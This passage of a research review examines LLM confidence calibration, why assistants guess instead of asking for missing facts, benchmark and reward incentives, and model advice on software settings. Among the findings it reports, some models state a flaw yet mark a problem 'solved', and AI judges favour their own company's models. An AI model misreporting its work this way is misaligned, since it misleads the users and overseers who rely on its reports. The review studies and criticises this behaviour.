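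Models also often use only a few different values when they state their confidence. Merdjanovska, Zaidan and Rücklé report in *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification* that Qwen3-32B used only eight values on one test, and that more than half of its figures were exactly 95%.

Zhang and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.135 between stated confidence and token probability across individual answers. The correlation was 0.48 when they compared averages for each combination of task, model and prompt. Stated confidence, which they call a "lossy channel", may therefore reflect the general kind of task but reveal little about a particular answer. It was less well calibrated in models tuned to follow instructions, as chat assistants are, with a calibration error of 0.287 against 0.191 for the untuned versions. Adding criticism or approval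 to the prompt could raise stated confidence without bringing it closer to token probability. Token probabilities can themselves be badly calibrated, so a stated figure that matched them closely could still be wrong.

### Whether the model has a better estimate inside

Miao and Ungar (2026) argue in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* that models often have a good estimate of their accuracy but do not report it. They studied versions of Llama 3.1, Qwen2.5 and Mistral with 7 to 8 billion parameters, which are small by current standards.

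Researchers had a model answer questions with no mention of confidence and recorded its activations, the numbers it computes internally. They fitted a linear probe, a weighted sum of those activations, to predict how often the model answered each question correctly over 50 attempts. In Qwen2.5-7B, the probe's output had a correlation of 0.80 with actual accuracy. A second probe predicted the confidence the model stated when asked only to rate itself.

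Each probe corresponds to a direction in the model's activation space. The cosine similarity between the two directions stayed below 0.04, where 1 means they coincide and 0 means they are at right angles. The model's stated confidence can therefore change while its internal estimate of accuracy barely changes, and vice versa.

Miao and Ungar then shifted the activations along the stated-confidence direction, adjusting the shift for each question so that the stated confidence would match the accuracy probe's estimate. On a set of mathematics problems, expected calibration error fell from 14.9 to 3.7 points for Llama, from 35.1 to 3.3 for Mistral and from 36.0 to 10.7 for Qwen. They conclude that the miscalibration comes from the readout rather than the model's knowledge.

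Other evidence suggests that the internal estimate is not always so good. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, activations separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of only 0.59. The estimate also cannot reflect facts about a private system that the model was never given. The summaries of server A and server B are identical, so they produce identical activations before the model begins its reply, and no probe of those activations can tell the servers apart.

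Miao and Ungar also found that asking for a confidence rating and a solution together made the problem worse. The similarity between the confidence and accuracy directions peaked at +0.26 when the model only rated itself, but reached −0.63 when the same prompt also asked for a solution. But that prompt asked for the rating first, so the result is weak evidence about ratings given after long reasoning. *Read Your Own Mind* (Podolak and Verma, 2025) found that DeepSeek R1-32B was regularly overconfident when it answered and then rated itself, and that forcing it to reason at length before answering greatly improved its ratings.

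A model's stated confidence may track whether it will stand by an answer more than whether the answer is right. Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, had models answer a question and rate their confidence. Later, each model saw its answer again and chose whether to give it to a user or reply "I don't know". In four models without extended reasoning, including GPT-4o, stated confidence usually predicted that choice better than it predicted whether the answer was right. For verbal ratings, the AUROC difference was between 0.05 and 0.26.

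If a model withholds every answer below some level of confidence, its confidence will predict whether it answers very well, even if that confidence reflects only evidence about accuracy. Kumaran therefore removed the part of stated confidence shared with token probability. The remainder still predicted whether the model would answer, but it was close to chance at predicting correctness. So when an engineer asks "Are you sure?" and the assistant stands by its advice, that is probably weak additional evidence that the advice is correct, since the same internal state may produce both replies.

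### Confidence in its own answers

When a chat assistant states its confidence, it is usually rating an answer it has just given. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) tested whether this affects the rating in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*. They showed models a question with a proposed answer and asked how likely the answer was to be right. The answer appeared in the assistant's turn in one version and in the user's message in the other.

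They tested six open models, two sizes each of Llama 3.1, Qwen3 and Gemma 3, on multiple-choice questions from 57 subjects. All six were more confident when the answer appeared as their own:

| How the researchers obtained the confidence | Average increase for the model's "own" answer |
|---|---|
| Probability that the model calls the answer true | 15.8 points |
| Stated percentage | 18.1 points |
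| Phrase from "very low" to "very high" | 26.8 points |

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues summarize this as up to 26% higher confidence. The effect varied widely. For stated percentages, it was 1.5 points in the larger Llama model and 35 points in the larger Qwen model. For the "own" answers in this test, the researchers placed each of the four options in the assistant's turn, one at a time, so the model had not chosen most of them. But the average increase was still 7.5 to 19.6 points on mathematics problems and open-ended questions. A smaller test of OpenAI's GPT-5.2 found increases of 7.6 to 22.2 points.

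A sycophantic model would do the opposite and become more confident in whatever the user proposes. But the user in this experiment supplied an answer without arguing for it. An engineer who insists that the problem is memory may get a different response.

The remedy is to present the model's answer as the user's. On the multiple-choice questions, this reduced calibration error by 9.8 to 26.1 points on average, depending on how the researchers obtained the model's confidence. An engineer could paste the recommendation into a new conversation, as a proposal from someone else, and ask how likely it is to be right.

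Presenting the answer options as the user's instead of the model's own did not make the models well calibrated. Only one of the four options can be right, so a model's confidence in them should add up to 100%. The totals averaged 198% to 315% when the options appeared as the model's own and 135% to 243% when they appeared as the user's. Confidence was generally higher in the first case for both right and wrong answers, so attributing the options to the user probably corrects the level of confidence more than the ranking of the answers.

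Starting a new conversation does not remove a model's tendency to agree with itself. In *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, Kim and Kang (2026) asked models to rate answers without telling them who had written them. On questions a model had got wrong, it was 4.4 points more confident in its own wrong answer than in another model's wrong answer. A new conversation also lacks any decisive fact about the server that was missing from the first.

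### How the measurement can change the winner

Studies disagree about whether stated confidence or token probability is the better signal of accuracy. In Kumaran's tests of models without extended reasoning, token probability ranked right answers above wrong ones more reliably than stated confidence did. Michael and colleagues found that stated confidence was slightly better calibrated than token probability in GPT-4o and Llama 3.1. The studies used different models, questions and measures, but Kim and Kang show that changing the measurement method alone can reverse the result.

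They asked five open models short factual questions, drawn from four datasets, and requested a guess and a probability. They then held each answer, its stated probability and its mark as right or wrong fixed, and computed the token probability of that same answer after different preceding text. The averages over the 20 combinations of model and dataset were:

| Signal for the same answers | AUROC |
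|---|---|
| Stated probability | 0.702 |
| Token probability after the bare question | 0.568 |
| Token probability after the prompt that produced the answer | 0.757 |

In 8 of the 20 combinations, the prompt used to compute the token scores clearly changed whether stated confidence or the token score was the better signal, even though the answers stayed the same. The average token score rose from 0.149 after the bare question to 0.732 after the full prompt, so the models appeared underconfident with the first and overconfident with the second. Most of the shift came from the wording of the instruction. One likely reason is that a bare question tends to lead to a full sentence, which makes a two-word answer improbable even when the model's confidence in the fact is high.

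Choices made after data collection can matter as much. Merdjanovska and colleagues found that measuring confidence by agreement across samples fell from the best-ranked method to the worst when they changed how they joined the points on an evaluation curve. *Calibration Is Not Enough* (2026) warns that a well-calibrated method can still give confidence values that fluctuate under small changes in a prompt. A good calibration score therefore applies to the kind of question and prompt used in the test, and a vendor's score on trivia questions is weak evidence of calibration on an engineer's free-form request.

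### Where confidence still helps

Stated confidence can still help rank answers, as the AUROC of 0.702 in Kim and Kang's tests suggests. On LifeEval, the correlation between stated confidence and the true probability averaged 0.94 for reasoning models and 0.48 for the other models.

*What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) tested a model called EF-8B on forecasts of news events. Its forecasts at 93% confidence came true 70% of the time, and those at 75% came true 44% of the time. The confidence levels were too high, but they ranked the forecasts fairly well, with an AUROC of 0.758. Someone who had kept a record of the results could read "93%" as about 70%. On questions from one unfamiliar news source, however, the AUROC fell to 0.587, and a correction learned from the old questions would have been little help in choosing which forecasts to doubt.

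Kumaran's results were even weaker. On difficult multiple-choice questions, the stated confidence of models without extended reasoning had an AUROC of 0.51 to 0.68. Wu and Xiao's tests with missing definitions gave an AUROC of about 0.62. Confidence seems to rank answers best when the text shows which questions are hard, and a thin summary may not show this.

Whether an assistant hedges at all may be more informative than which hedge it uses. *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* compared how 13 models ranked their own hedges by internal confidence on different tasks. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, the average correlation between rankings was 0.86 with unhedged sentences included and 0.39 without them. For Qwen3-32B, it fell from 0.88 to 0.27. A "probably" from an assistant that rarely hedges may therefore be worth noticing.

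Newer models are not always better calibrated. *The Dunning-Kruger Effect in Large Language Models* (Ghosh and Panday, 2026) reports that Gemini 2.5 Pro was the most accurate of four models, at 81%, but stated 99.5% confidence on average. Its confidence had almost no correlation with correctness. The smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 was right 75% of the time and stated 86% confidence. These gaps are approximate because another model in the study scored far below guessing on a multiple-choice test, which suggests a grading fault. Among later models, GPT-5.2 was more confident in its "own" answers, and Kumaran reports that Gemini 3 Flash's stated confidence also tracked commitment more than correctness. Both models are older than GPT-6-astra, which Wu and Xiao tested.

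Training aimed at calibration helps. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) describes one such method, CalibSFT. When confidence was averaged over attempts that gave the same answer, CalibSFT cut calibration error from 17.6 to 9.7 points on questions like those in training, and from 30.5 to 18.2 points on unfamiliar ones.

Greater ability can also reduce a model's average overconfidence on exams without improving its advice about private systems. As models get better, more exam questions become easy for them, and the hard-easy effect predicts less overconfidence on those exams, or even underconfidence, as with GPT-o3 on the LSAT puzzles.

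## Why models answer instead of asking for what is missing

Server B's owner would get better advice if the assistant asked what the busy threads are waiting for. To do that, the assistant has to notice that the metrics fit more than one cause and then let this change its reply. It helps to separate three steps:

- Noticing means that the model has picked up that something in the request is wrong or missing. Researchers often test for it by asking the model directly.
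- Reporting means that the reply mentions the problem.
- Acting means that the problem changes the advice. The assistant asks a question, attaches a condition or declines to recommend anything yet.

A model can mention a gap and still give advice that ignores it. If it replies, "Increase the pool to 128 threads. Lock contention can cause similar symptoms," it mentions the right alternative but still tells server B's owner to make the wrong change. With some gaps, such as the standby database's unusual job, the model has no sign that anything is missing. But models often answer anyway even when they could notice the gap.

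### Recognizing ambiguity without asking

*Knowing but Not Showing* (Su and Cardie, 2026) used the same questions to test whether models notice ambiguity and whether they act on it. The study drew 1,000 factual questions from AmbigQA, a public dataset, and 575 of them had more than one reasonable reading. For example, "Who played Annie?" has a different answer for each of the 1982, 1999 and 2014 versions. In one test, ten models judged whether each question was ambiguous. In another, they responded to the questions, and a separate model checked each reply for an answer, a refusal or a clarifying question.

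Most of the models correctly labeled 60% to 80% of the ambiguous questions. But when asked to answer, they typically gave an answer more than 95% of the time and almost never refused. The Claude models asked the most clarifying questions, but for at most about 5% of the ambiguous questions.

The true gap between noticing ambiguity and acting on it is probably smaller than these figures. Most of the models also called many clear questions ambiguous, so some of their correct labels may only show that they readily say "ambiguous" once somebody raises the possibility. In the second test, the models were also told to answer directly, which discourages questions. The rates may not hold for current assistants because the models are old, ranging from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-4.1, with two Claude 3.5 models and two from the Qwen2.5 family.

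Su and Cardie also repeated the tests with Wikipedia passages attached to each question. Average accuracy rose from 54% to 67% on clear questions and from 46% to 55% on ambiguous ones, but the models asked even fewer clarifying questions and got no better at recognizing ambiguity. Su and Cardie suggest that the passages mainly signal that the question is answerable. If technical requests work the same way, pasting in a configuration file may make an assistant's answer more accurate but also make the assistant less likely to ask about anything outside the file.

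### Stating a flaw and still reporting "solved"

Newer models do much better when the problem contains a contradiction. *Language Models Can Notice an Impossible Engineering Problem Yet Still Report It* (Yang and Wang, 2026) tested 14 models on 30 pairs of mechanics problems. In each pair, one problem was sound and the other had one value or assumption changed to make it impossible. Two independent numerical methods checked every answer. The prompt did not warn that a problem might be flawed, but each reply had to end with a status of "solved" or "cannot solve".

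In one pair, a loaded beam rests on a bed that can push up on it but not pull it down. The loads lift the beam's left end by 3.49 millimeters, but the flawed version gives a gauge reading of 2.84 millimeters downward. Four models handled it in four ways:

- GPT-6-Astra pointed out the contradiction and reported "cannot solve".
- Claude Fable 5.1 pointed out the contradiction, ignored the gauge, solved the remaining problem and reported "solved".
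- Claude Sonnet 5 considered the gauge reading but took it as proof that the end had stayed down.
- Claude Haiku 4.5 used the reading in its calculation without questioning it.

Yang and Wang counted a reply as a rejection if it reported "cannot solve" or withheld a required answer. Models rejected between 2 of the 30 flawed problems (Haiku 4.5) and all 30 (Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6-Astra and GPT-5.6-Sol). Skill at mechanics explains only part of this range. On a separate set of 25 sound problems, GPT-5.5 solved 16 and Claude Opus 4.8 19, but GPT-5.5 rejected 28 flawed problems and Opus 4.8 only 7. gpt-oss-120b rejected 10 flawed problems but also 14 sound ones, each time because the calculation was too hard to do by hand.

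Three recent models, Fable 5.1, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Opus 5, failed to reject a flawed problem in 12 of 90 replies, though all 12 replies stated the flaw. In 11 of them, the model solved a corrected problem and still reported the original as "solved". Software that read only the status would miss the correction, which an engineer would see by reading the whole reply. Five of the 11 corrections appeared only in the prose and not in the structured part of the answer.

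Eight of the 12 came from the beam-and-gauge family, where ignoring one suspicious reading is a natural fix, so the pattern may be less common elsewhere. AI raters classified what the replies said, and no human experts checked their work, but separate numerical checks supported the finding that the models had solved corrected problems.

### Changing the options a model can choose from

Yang and Wang later retested four Claude models with a different final field. They replaced the status "cannot solve" with "flawed" and asked for the type of defect and a reason. The instructions still did not tell the models to check for flaws.

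| Model | Flawed problems rejected: "cannot solve" offered | Flawed problems rejected: "flawed" offered | Sound problems solved: "cannot solve" offered | Sound problems solved: "flawed" offered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5 | 12 of 30 | 30 of 30 | 28 of 30 | 30 of 30 |
| Opus 4.8 | 9 of 30 | 30 of 30 | 24 of 30 | 19 of 30 |
| Sonnet 5.5 | 27 of 30 | 30 of 30 | 29 of 30 | 25 of 30 |
| Sonnet 5 | 0 of 16 | 15 of 16 | 11 of 16 | 7 of 16 |

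The new field may prompt models to check for flaws, as it seems to do more than help them report those they have already noticed. Most of the earlier replies in which Opus 4.8 missed a flaw had not mentioned it, yet with the new field the model rejected every flawed problem. However, three of the four models solved fewer sound problems with the field.

The table also shows how much results can vary between runs. With the original field, Opus 5 had rejected 23, 26 and 29 flawed problems in three earlier runs, but it rejected only 12 in this one. Yang and Wang could not tell whether the provider had changed the model or whether its results vary more than the earlier runs showed.

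### A contradiction is easier to find than a missing fact

A model that rejects all 30 impossible problems might still not ask server B's owner about the threads. Working through the mechanics of the impossible beam problem reveals a contradiction, because the end must rise but the gauge shows it falling. The server metrics are consistent with each other, so analyzing them more carefully reveals nothing wrong. To notice that information is missing, the assistant has to think of a second system that would produce the same figures and check whether that system needs different advice.

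The right response also differs: when two facts conflict, the assistant can name them and ask which is wrong, but when a fact is missing, it has to work out which of many unstated facts would change the decision. The logic-puzzle tests showed that models often fail at this even when they know a puzzle is incomplete.

Yang and Wang's simpler set of 20 pairs includes missing data as one of five kinds of defect. The same three recent models missed 23 of the 60 flawed problems, though they stated the flaw in 11 of those 23 replies. They missed 38% on this set and 13% on the harder one, so results from the impossible problems may not generalize. However, the simpler set mixes missing data with contradictions and false premises.

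### How defaults fill the gap

Financial questions are closer to the server case, because the answer often depends on a fact that the user leaves out. In *Right Numbers, Wrong Questions*, Yadav, Devadiga and colleagues (2026) studied questions about Indian mutual funds, for which they could calculate the correct answer under each reading. They call a reply "frame collapse" when it commits to one reading of an incomplete question without establishing or stating that reading.

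In the first study, the models received a single record whose label did not make clear what its number measured. One question asked how much new money had flowed into a category of funds. The record gave a figure labeled "growth", which was the month's change in the value of the funds' assets. GPT-4.1 reported this figure as the inflow, giving an answer 2.9 times too large.

GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3.8 27B gave 96 wrong answers out of 126 when the record held a figure other than the one requested, but only 7 out of 126 when it held every candidate figure, each clearly labeled. The models asked the user a question in only one of the 162 answers based on an ambiguous record. However, they were instructed to use any data they received, which may have discouraged questions.

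Four of the five other models did no better, with 99 to 113 wrong answers out of 126. The fifth, GPT-6.1 Sol, gave 38 wrong answers and mostly pointed out what was missing or asked a question. An engineer faces the same risk with a dashboard field called `latency`, which might hold the average response time or the time of the slowest 1% of requests.

In a later test, the correct answer depended on facts about the investor. India withholds tax when a non-resident sells units in certain debt funds, so in one case the investor should have received 536,350 rupees, rather than the 552,835 a resident would have received. When the researchers removed residency from the investor's profile, Gemini 3.1 Pro gave the figure for a resident. Forcing the model to look up a fact ensured that it fetched the fact, but it could still fail to use it. The newest models looked up the fact without prompting.

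The main models in this test were chosen because they had failed in earlier trials, so the results show how such errors arise but not how common they are. The errors are also hard to catch afterwards, because the number in the reply matches the number in the data. An AI judge caught mislabeled figures only when it was given the meaning of each field, and it still passed answers that relied on a different interpretation without stating it. Prevention worked better. When a prompt made one open model state what the question asked for and what each field measured before answering, the model gave fewer wrong answers, mostly because it asked the user more often.

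### The measured rate depends on the judge

Deciding whether a reply is cautious enough takes more judgment than recognizing a clarifying question. In *Evaluating medical AI under missing information*, Afrasyab (2026) deleted the second half of the user's last message in 50 medical conversations. Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5, Grok 4.3 and Gemini 3.5 Flash replied to the shortened conversations, then judged whether each reply acknowledged the missing information, asked about it or expressed suitable uncertainty.

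On 50 of these replies, the four AI judges' approval rates ranged from 66% to 84%. Two independent clinicians, who did not know which model had written each reply, approved 52% and 70%. All four judges were significantly more lenient than the stricter clinician. The AI judges also tended to favor models from their own company, and excluding those same-company ratings changed which model appeared to overcommit least.

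Cutting a message in half does not always remove something important. Afrasyab found that 14 of the 33 different shortened conversations behind the 50 replies were still answerable. For the 28 replies where the task was medical and an important fact really was missing, the AI judges' average approval rate was 29 points above the human panel's, compared with 21 points for all 50 replies. Afrasyab was one of the three people on that panel and also decided which facts were important. Even so, when a company reports how often its assistant handles missing information well, it matters who did the grading.

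### Why guessing scores well

One explanation for why models answer instead of asking is that most tests reward answering. *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, a 2025 preprint, makes this argument, and Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) develop it further in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*.

Suppose a test gives 1 point for a right answer and 0 points for a wrong answer or "I don't know". If the model's best answer has a chance p of being right, the expected score is p for answering and 0 for saying "I don't know", so answering has the higher expected score whenever p is above zero.

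Now suppose that each wrong answer costs L points. The expected score for answering becomes

p − L(1 − p)

which is positive only if p > L / (1 + L). To make answering pay only above some confidence threshold t, the test can set the penalty at L = t / (1 − t), because then

p − (1 − p) × t / (1 − t) = (p − t) / (1 − t)

which is positive exactly when p > t. The penalty is 1 point for a threshold of 50%, 3 points for 75% and 9 points for 90%.

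In the two-server example, an adviser who always recommends 128 threads is right 70% of the time. With no penalty for wrong answers, the adviser averages 0.7 points. A 1-point penalty lowers the average to 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. A 3-point penalty lowers it to 0.7 − 0.9 = −0.2, so the adviser should learn more before recommending anything.

Most benchmarks don't penalize a wrong answer more than an admission of uncertainty. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine grade answers only as right or wrong and give no credit for "I don't know". One of the nine is SWE-bench, which tests whether a model can repair real software. A request for clarification usually earns no credit either. This grading can rank a model that guesses above one that makes fewer errors. In the paper's example, OpenAI's o4-mini answered almost every question in SimpleQA, a set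 of factual questions, and got more than three quarters of them wrong. It still had slightly higher accuracy than GPT-5-mini, which declined many questions and made far fewer errors.

The inequality proves which strategy earns the highest score, but not that benchmarks made any particular assistant behave this way. That causal claim depends on the observation that developers use such scores to choose data, training methods and models. The preprint also excludes errors that depend on context outside the prompt, such as when a user says "phones" but means landlines, so the rest of its theory does not cover server B's hidden lock. The scoring inequality still applies, because it requires only some probability of being right.

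Reinforcement learning can build the same incentive into training, because it strengthens whatever answers earn a high reward. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) reports that rewarding only correct answers often harms calibration, because wrong guesses carry no penalty. Its method adds a Brier score to the reward, which penalizes the squared difference between stated confidence and the outcome. The penalty for a wrong answer is 0.81 at 90% confidence and 0.25 at 50%. Calibration improved substantially and accuracy stayed high, which supports the view that the reward is part of the problem.

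### Telling the model what a mistake costs

If scoring rules encourage guessing, one remedy is to state a different rule in the prompt, such as "answer only if you are more than 75% sure". Kalai and colleagues recommend this for benchmarks, but later tests show that models follow such rules poorly.

In *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, Moon (2026) tested 12 versions of small open models, with 3 to 8 billion parameters, on short factual questions. With a stated confidence threshold of 75%, the models declined 20% of the questions on average. When Moon added a line telling them to reply with only an answer or "I abstain", they declined 91%. But with that line, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% changed the rate by less than one percentage point. Without it, raising the threshold made the models decline slightly fewer questions, when they should have declined more.

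The models barely followed the threshold even when the prompt told them how likely their own answer was to be right. Two larger models, Qwen3-14B and Phi-4, applied the threshold to a probability in the prompt but hardly applied it when deciding whether to answer on their own. Offering an alternative to answering therefore changed behavior far more than stating the stakes. The "flawed" status had a similar effect in the mechanics problems.

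Larger commercial models respond somewhat better. When Kalai and colleagues tested Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5, all four declined more questions as the threshold rose. But Moon notes that at thresholds of 75% and 90%, each would have scored higher by declining every question.

Whether a model declines to answer also depends on the type of question. *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) tested 11 models on 1,273 medical questions under five penalty rules. No model declined any question, although their error rates ranged from 6% to 36%. Several of the models declined some graduate-level science questions, and GPT-4o declined about 21% of them when the penalty for a mistake was 100 points.

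Despite these failures, a model's confidence can still affect what it does. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, confidence measured inside GPT-4o was about ten times as strong a predictor of whether it would decline a question as the question's difficulty or the other factors tested. The model was not told how confident it had to be to answer. GPT-4o seems to have its own cutoff, and a sentence in the prompt may do little to change it.

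A penalty also gives a model a reason to decline but no information about how likely it is to be right, a limit that *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) points out for an equivalent scoring rule. With a 90% threshold, an assistant that puts its chance of being right about server B at 95% would be following the rule correctly if it recommended more threads, even if that estimate is too high.

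### How preference training can reward definite answers

Developers also train assistants on preferences. People or other models compare two replies to the same request and choose the better one. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a second model learns to predict these choices, and the assistant learns to produce replies that the second model scores highly. Other methods train the assistant directly on the compared replies.

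Suppose a rater compares two replies to server B's owner. One recommends 128 threads and explains why, and the other asks what the threads are waiting for. Without access to the server, the rater cannot tell that 128 threads would make requests four times slower, and may prefer the first reply because it looks more complete than a question. If raters often choose this way, the assistant learns to give definite answers whether or not the summary supports them.

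*On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) reports, citing earlier work, that raters often prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones. Su and Cardie offer a similar explanation for why models answer without asking clarifying questions, but they did not test it.

Some measurements fit this account. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* reprints OpenAI's results showing that GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions before reinforcement learning and less so afterwards. Moon compared models before and after preference training in four open training recipes. Overconfidence on multiple-choice questions rose in all four, by 9.3 points on average, while accuracy barely changed.

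This evidence is suggestive but indirect, because none of these studies measured whether preference training makes an assistant ask fewer questions. Moon compared existing versions of the models without varying the raters' preferences, and two of the four recipes are nearly the same. Most of the change came from probabilities becoming more extreme overall. Once Moon rescaled them, calibration and the ability to rank right answers above wrong ones were almost the same as before preference training. The models also scored better under the stated 75% threshold after preference training, so becoming more overconfident on multiple-choice questions did not make them worse at declining to answer.

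### What developers say they want

Kalai and colleagues summarize the Model Spec, OpenAI's published guidelines for its models, as ranking a correct answer above no answer and no answer above a wrong one. They call this ranking "vague" because it does not specify how much better each outcome is than the next. If a correct answer earns 1 point and no answer earns 0, a penalty of 0.01 points for a wrong answer fits the ranking and makes answering worthwhile at 1% confidence. A penalty of 9 points also fits the ranking, but makes answering worthwhile only above 90% confidence.

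Anthropic has described its Claude models as trained to be "helpful, honest, and harmless". That description also leaves open whether a model should answer or ask, since an immediate recommendation may seem more helpful to server B's owner but a question may seem more honest.

Models also do not always follow their developers' guidelines. *SpecEval* (Ahmed, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) generated test prompts for more than 100 published statements about how models should behave and used AI judges to rate the replies. Claude 3.7 Sonnet followed Anthropic's 2023 constitution, its statement of principles for Claude, 84% of the time, and GPT-4.1 followed OpenAI's guidelines 79% of the time. Both the models and the 2023 constitution are now old, and the scores cover all kinds of behavior, not just handling uncertainty. The judges were also sometimes too literal, marking down replies that explained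 how to perform CPR in an emergency because the guideline called for generic advice and a disclaimer.

### When a question is not worth asking

An assistant that asked about every unstated fact would be tiresome and often no more accurate. Asking takes the user's time, and the user may not know the answer. A question is also wasted if no likely answer would change the advice.

A rough calculation shows when a question is worth asking. Suppose recommending 128 threads is wrong for 30% of owners, and a question would reliably identify those owners.

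expected saving = 0.3 × cost of a wrong change

The same summary can justify a question in one setting and an immediate suggestion in another. If a wrong change causes an hour of trouble on a live shop, asking first saves 18 minutes on average, so it is worthwhile even if the owner needs 5 minutes to find the answer. On a test server where the owner can undo the change in 10 minutes, asking saves only 3 minutes on average, so trying the change is quicker.

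*Position* (Jo, De Simone and colleagues, 2026) compares how two training methods balance answering with asking questions. Both methods aim to make assistants better at working with users over a whole conversation. CollabLLM often produced complete, polished work before the user had made important decisions. Star-Gate tended to ask generic and sometimes unnecessary questions that delayed useful help. The comparison uses selected examples from writing, education and personal advice, so it shows that both failures occur but not how often, or how much the extra questions bother people.

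Jo and colleagues also argue that users often have not yet worked out what they want, so a clarifying question cannot simply recover a hidden goal. The server problem is easier in this respect, because the lock exists whether or not the owner has thought about it, and the owner can check for it.

Moon's results suggest how much useful help excessive caution can discard. With a 50% threshold and the "I abstain" line, the models answered only 7% of the questions. When Moon instead used a separate calculation to decide which answers to release, based on the models' ratings of them, it released 46% of the answers, and 71% of those were right. Moon had trained the calculation on correct answers to the same set of questions, and it did much worse when tuned on one dataset and applied to another. An engineering team would therefore need records from its own kind of requests to tune it.

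### Training models to ask

Training can make a model ask better questions. *Teaching Language Models To Gather Information Proactively* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) used writing tasks from professionals in 25 fields. The model saw the goal and the basic facts but not the recommended procedure or the requirements for the finished document. It could ask up to five questions of a second model, which played the user and knew the hidden details.

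The researchers did not wait to see whether the finished document was good. They rewarded each question immediately, with 1 point if answering it would draw on at least one hidden sentence and 0 otherwise. After the questions, GPT-4o wrote the document, and another model checked what share of the requirements it met. The researchers compared three versions of Qwen-2.5-7B, a small open model:

| Version asking the questions | Share of requirements met |
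|---|---|
| Original model | 0.50 |
| Trained to imitate example conversations | 0.46 |
| Trained with rewards for uncovering hidden details | 0.65 |

Imitating example conversations lowered the score, and also lowered GPT-4o's from 0.51 to 0.47. Copying the form of good questions apparently did not teach either model which facts were missing. The version trained with rewards also beat OpenAI's o3-mini, and human raters preferred its questions. But its advantage was much smaller on technology tasks, where it scored 0.53, compared with 0.48 for the original model and 0.52 for o3-mini.

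The simulated user also always knew the answers and never grew impatient, whereas a real engineer may be busy or may never have profiled the server. The reward gives a question the same point for uncovering any hidden fact, whether that is the required length of a document or something the whole document depends on. An assistant trained this way to give server advice could earn as much by asking for the name of the operating system as by asking what the threads are waiting for. To favor facts that affect the advice, the reward would have to depend on whether the answer changes the recommendation, with a deduction for the user's time.

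Training a model to withhold answers can also give fragile results. Moon trained OLMo 3 7B, another small open model, to answer only above a stated confidence threshold of 50% or 90%. At a new threshold of 75%, the model answered 1% of the questions. When Moon added "Keep your reply to a few words" to the prompt, it answered more than 93%.

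## Errors in advice on settings, speed and faults

When an assistant answers without asking for missing facts, its typical mistake depends on the question. If asked about settings, it applies a general rule to a system that is an exception. If asked about slow code, it changes the wrong part of the program. If asked about a fault, it names a plausible cause without evidence. Researchers have tested models on all three kinds of advice without letting them run or measure the system.

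### Choosing settings from general knowledge

Spieker and colleagues published their tests in July 2025. They used Claude 3.7 Sonnet, GPT-4o, DeepSeek R1 and Llama 4 Maverick, and added GPT-4.1 for two of the three tasks. They took the eight programs from a set that Lesoil and colleagues had measured.

The models usually identified the options that matter most. The researchers asked four of them, 20 times each, to rank the options that raise the bitrate of a video encoded with x264. The top options were `crf` and `qp`, which control how much picture detail x264 discards, and `preset`, which changes many options at once to trade speed against compression. When the researchers encoded videos to check the order, `crf` had the largest effect, as most models had ranked it. But `qp` had a larger effect than `preset`, and most models had ranked `preset` higher.

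The models also changed the order when they answered again. The average correlation between a model's top-three lists (1 means the same order every time) was 0.74 for GPT-4o but only 0.47 for Claude. Beyond the top five, the lists varied much more, and Claude named 46 different options in 20 attempts. An engineer can use such a list to decide which options to test, preferably after pooling several answers, but it is a poor guide to which option matters most.

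The models did much worse when they were given a description of the input and two complete configurations and asked which would perform better. Averaged over the eight programs, the five models chose correctly about 48% to 54% of the time, and guessing would get 50%. These percentages are converted from the average rank of the better configuration, which Spieker and colleagues report as 1.46 to 1.52. A rank of 1 means the model always picked the better configuration, and 2 means it never did.

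Some of the results behind these averages were worse than guessing. When the models ranked five configurations, a random ranking would put the best one in position 3 on average. For x264, DeepSeek R1 put it at 1.60, but the other four models put it between 4.04 and 4.30, close to last. Those four rankings seem to reflect some knowledge of the options, applied backwards. One possible reason is that experts usually recommend options that save bits, while the goal in this task was the highest bitrate.

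Missing facts about the input don't explain all of these failures. The ranking of ImageMagick configurations depends little on the input, yet the models averaged between 1.50 and 1.70 on pairs of them, no better than chance. They probably did not know how the options combine, and a fuller summary of the input would not have told them.

The models did best when they wrote a whole x264 command. For each of 30 videos, each model wrote five commands meant to maximize the bitrate, and the researchers ran them. All five models clearly beat the default settings. They also beat x264's presets, which averaged 2.3 times the default bitrate. One command from DeepSeek R1 reached about 840 times the default. Adding x264's full help text to the prompt made no significant difference. Spieker and colleagues suggest that the models may already have learned the text in training, or that the useful facts concern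 how options interact with the video and the hardware, which isn't covered in any manual.

But maximizing bitrate is an easy and unusual goal. People normally want a low bitrate for a given quality, to keep files small. Setting `qp` or `crf` to 0 makes x264 keep nearly all the detail, which makes the file larger whatever the video shows. The same choice is therefore close to best for every video, so even a thin summary is enough. Making a small file that still looks good involves a trade-off that depends on the footage, which this experiment did not test.

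### One database setting and two conflicting rules

The PostgreSQL database can find rows by reading a whole table in order or by using an index to jump to the pages it needs. Before running a query, it estimates how much work each plan would take, called its cost, and picks the plan with the lowest estimate. The setting `random_page_cost` is the estimated cost of fetching a page out of order, relative to 1 for the next page in sequence. The default is 4.

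Suppose a table has 10,000 pages and a query needs 3,000 of them, scattered throughout. Ignoring processor time, the estimates are:

whole table = 10,000 × 1 = 10,000

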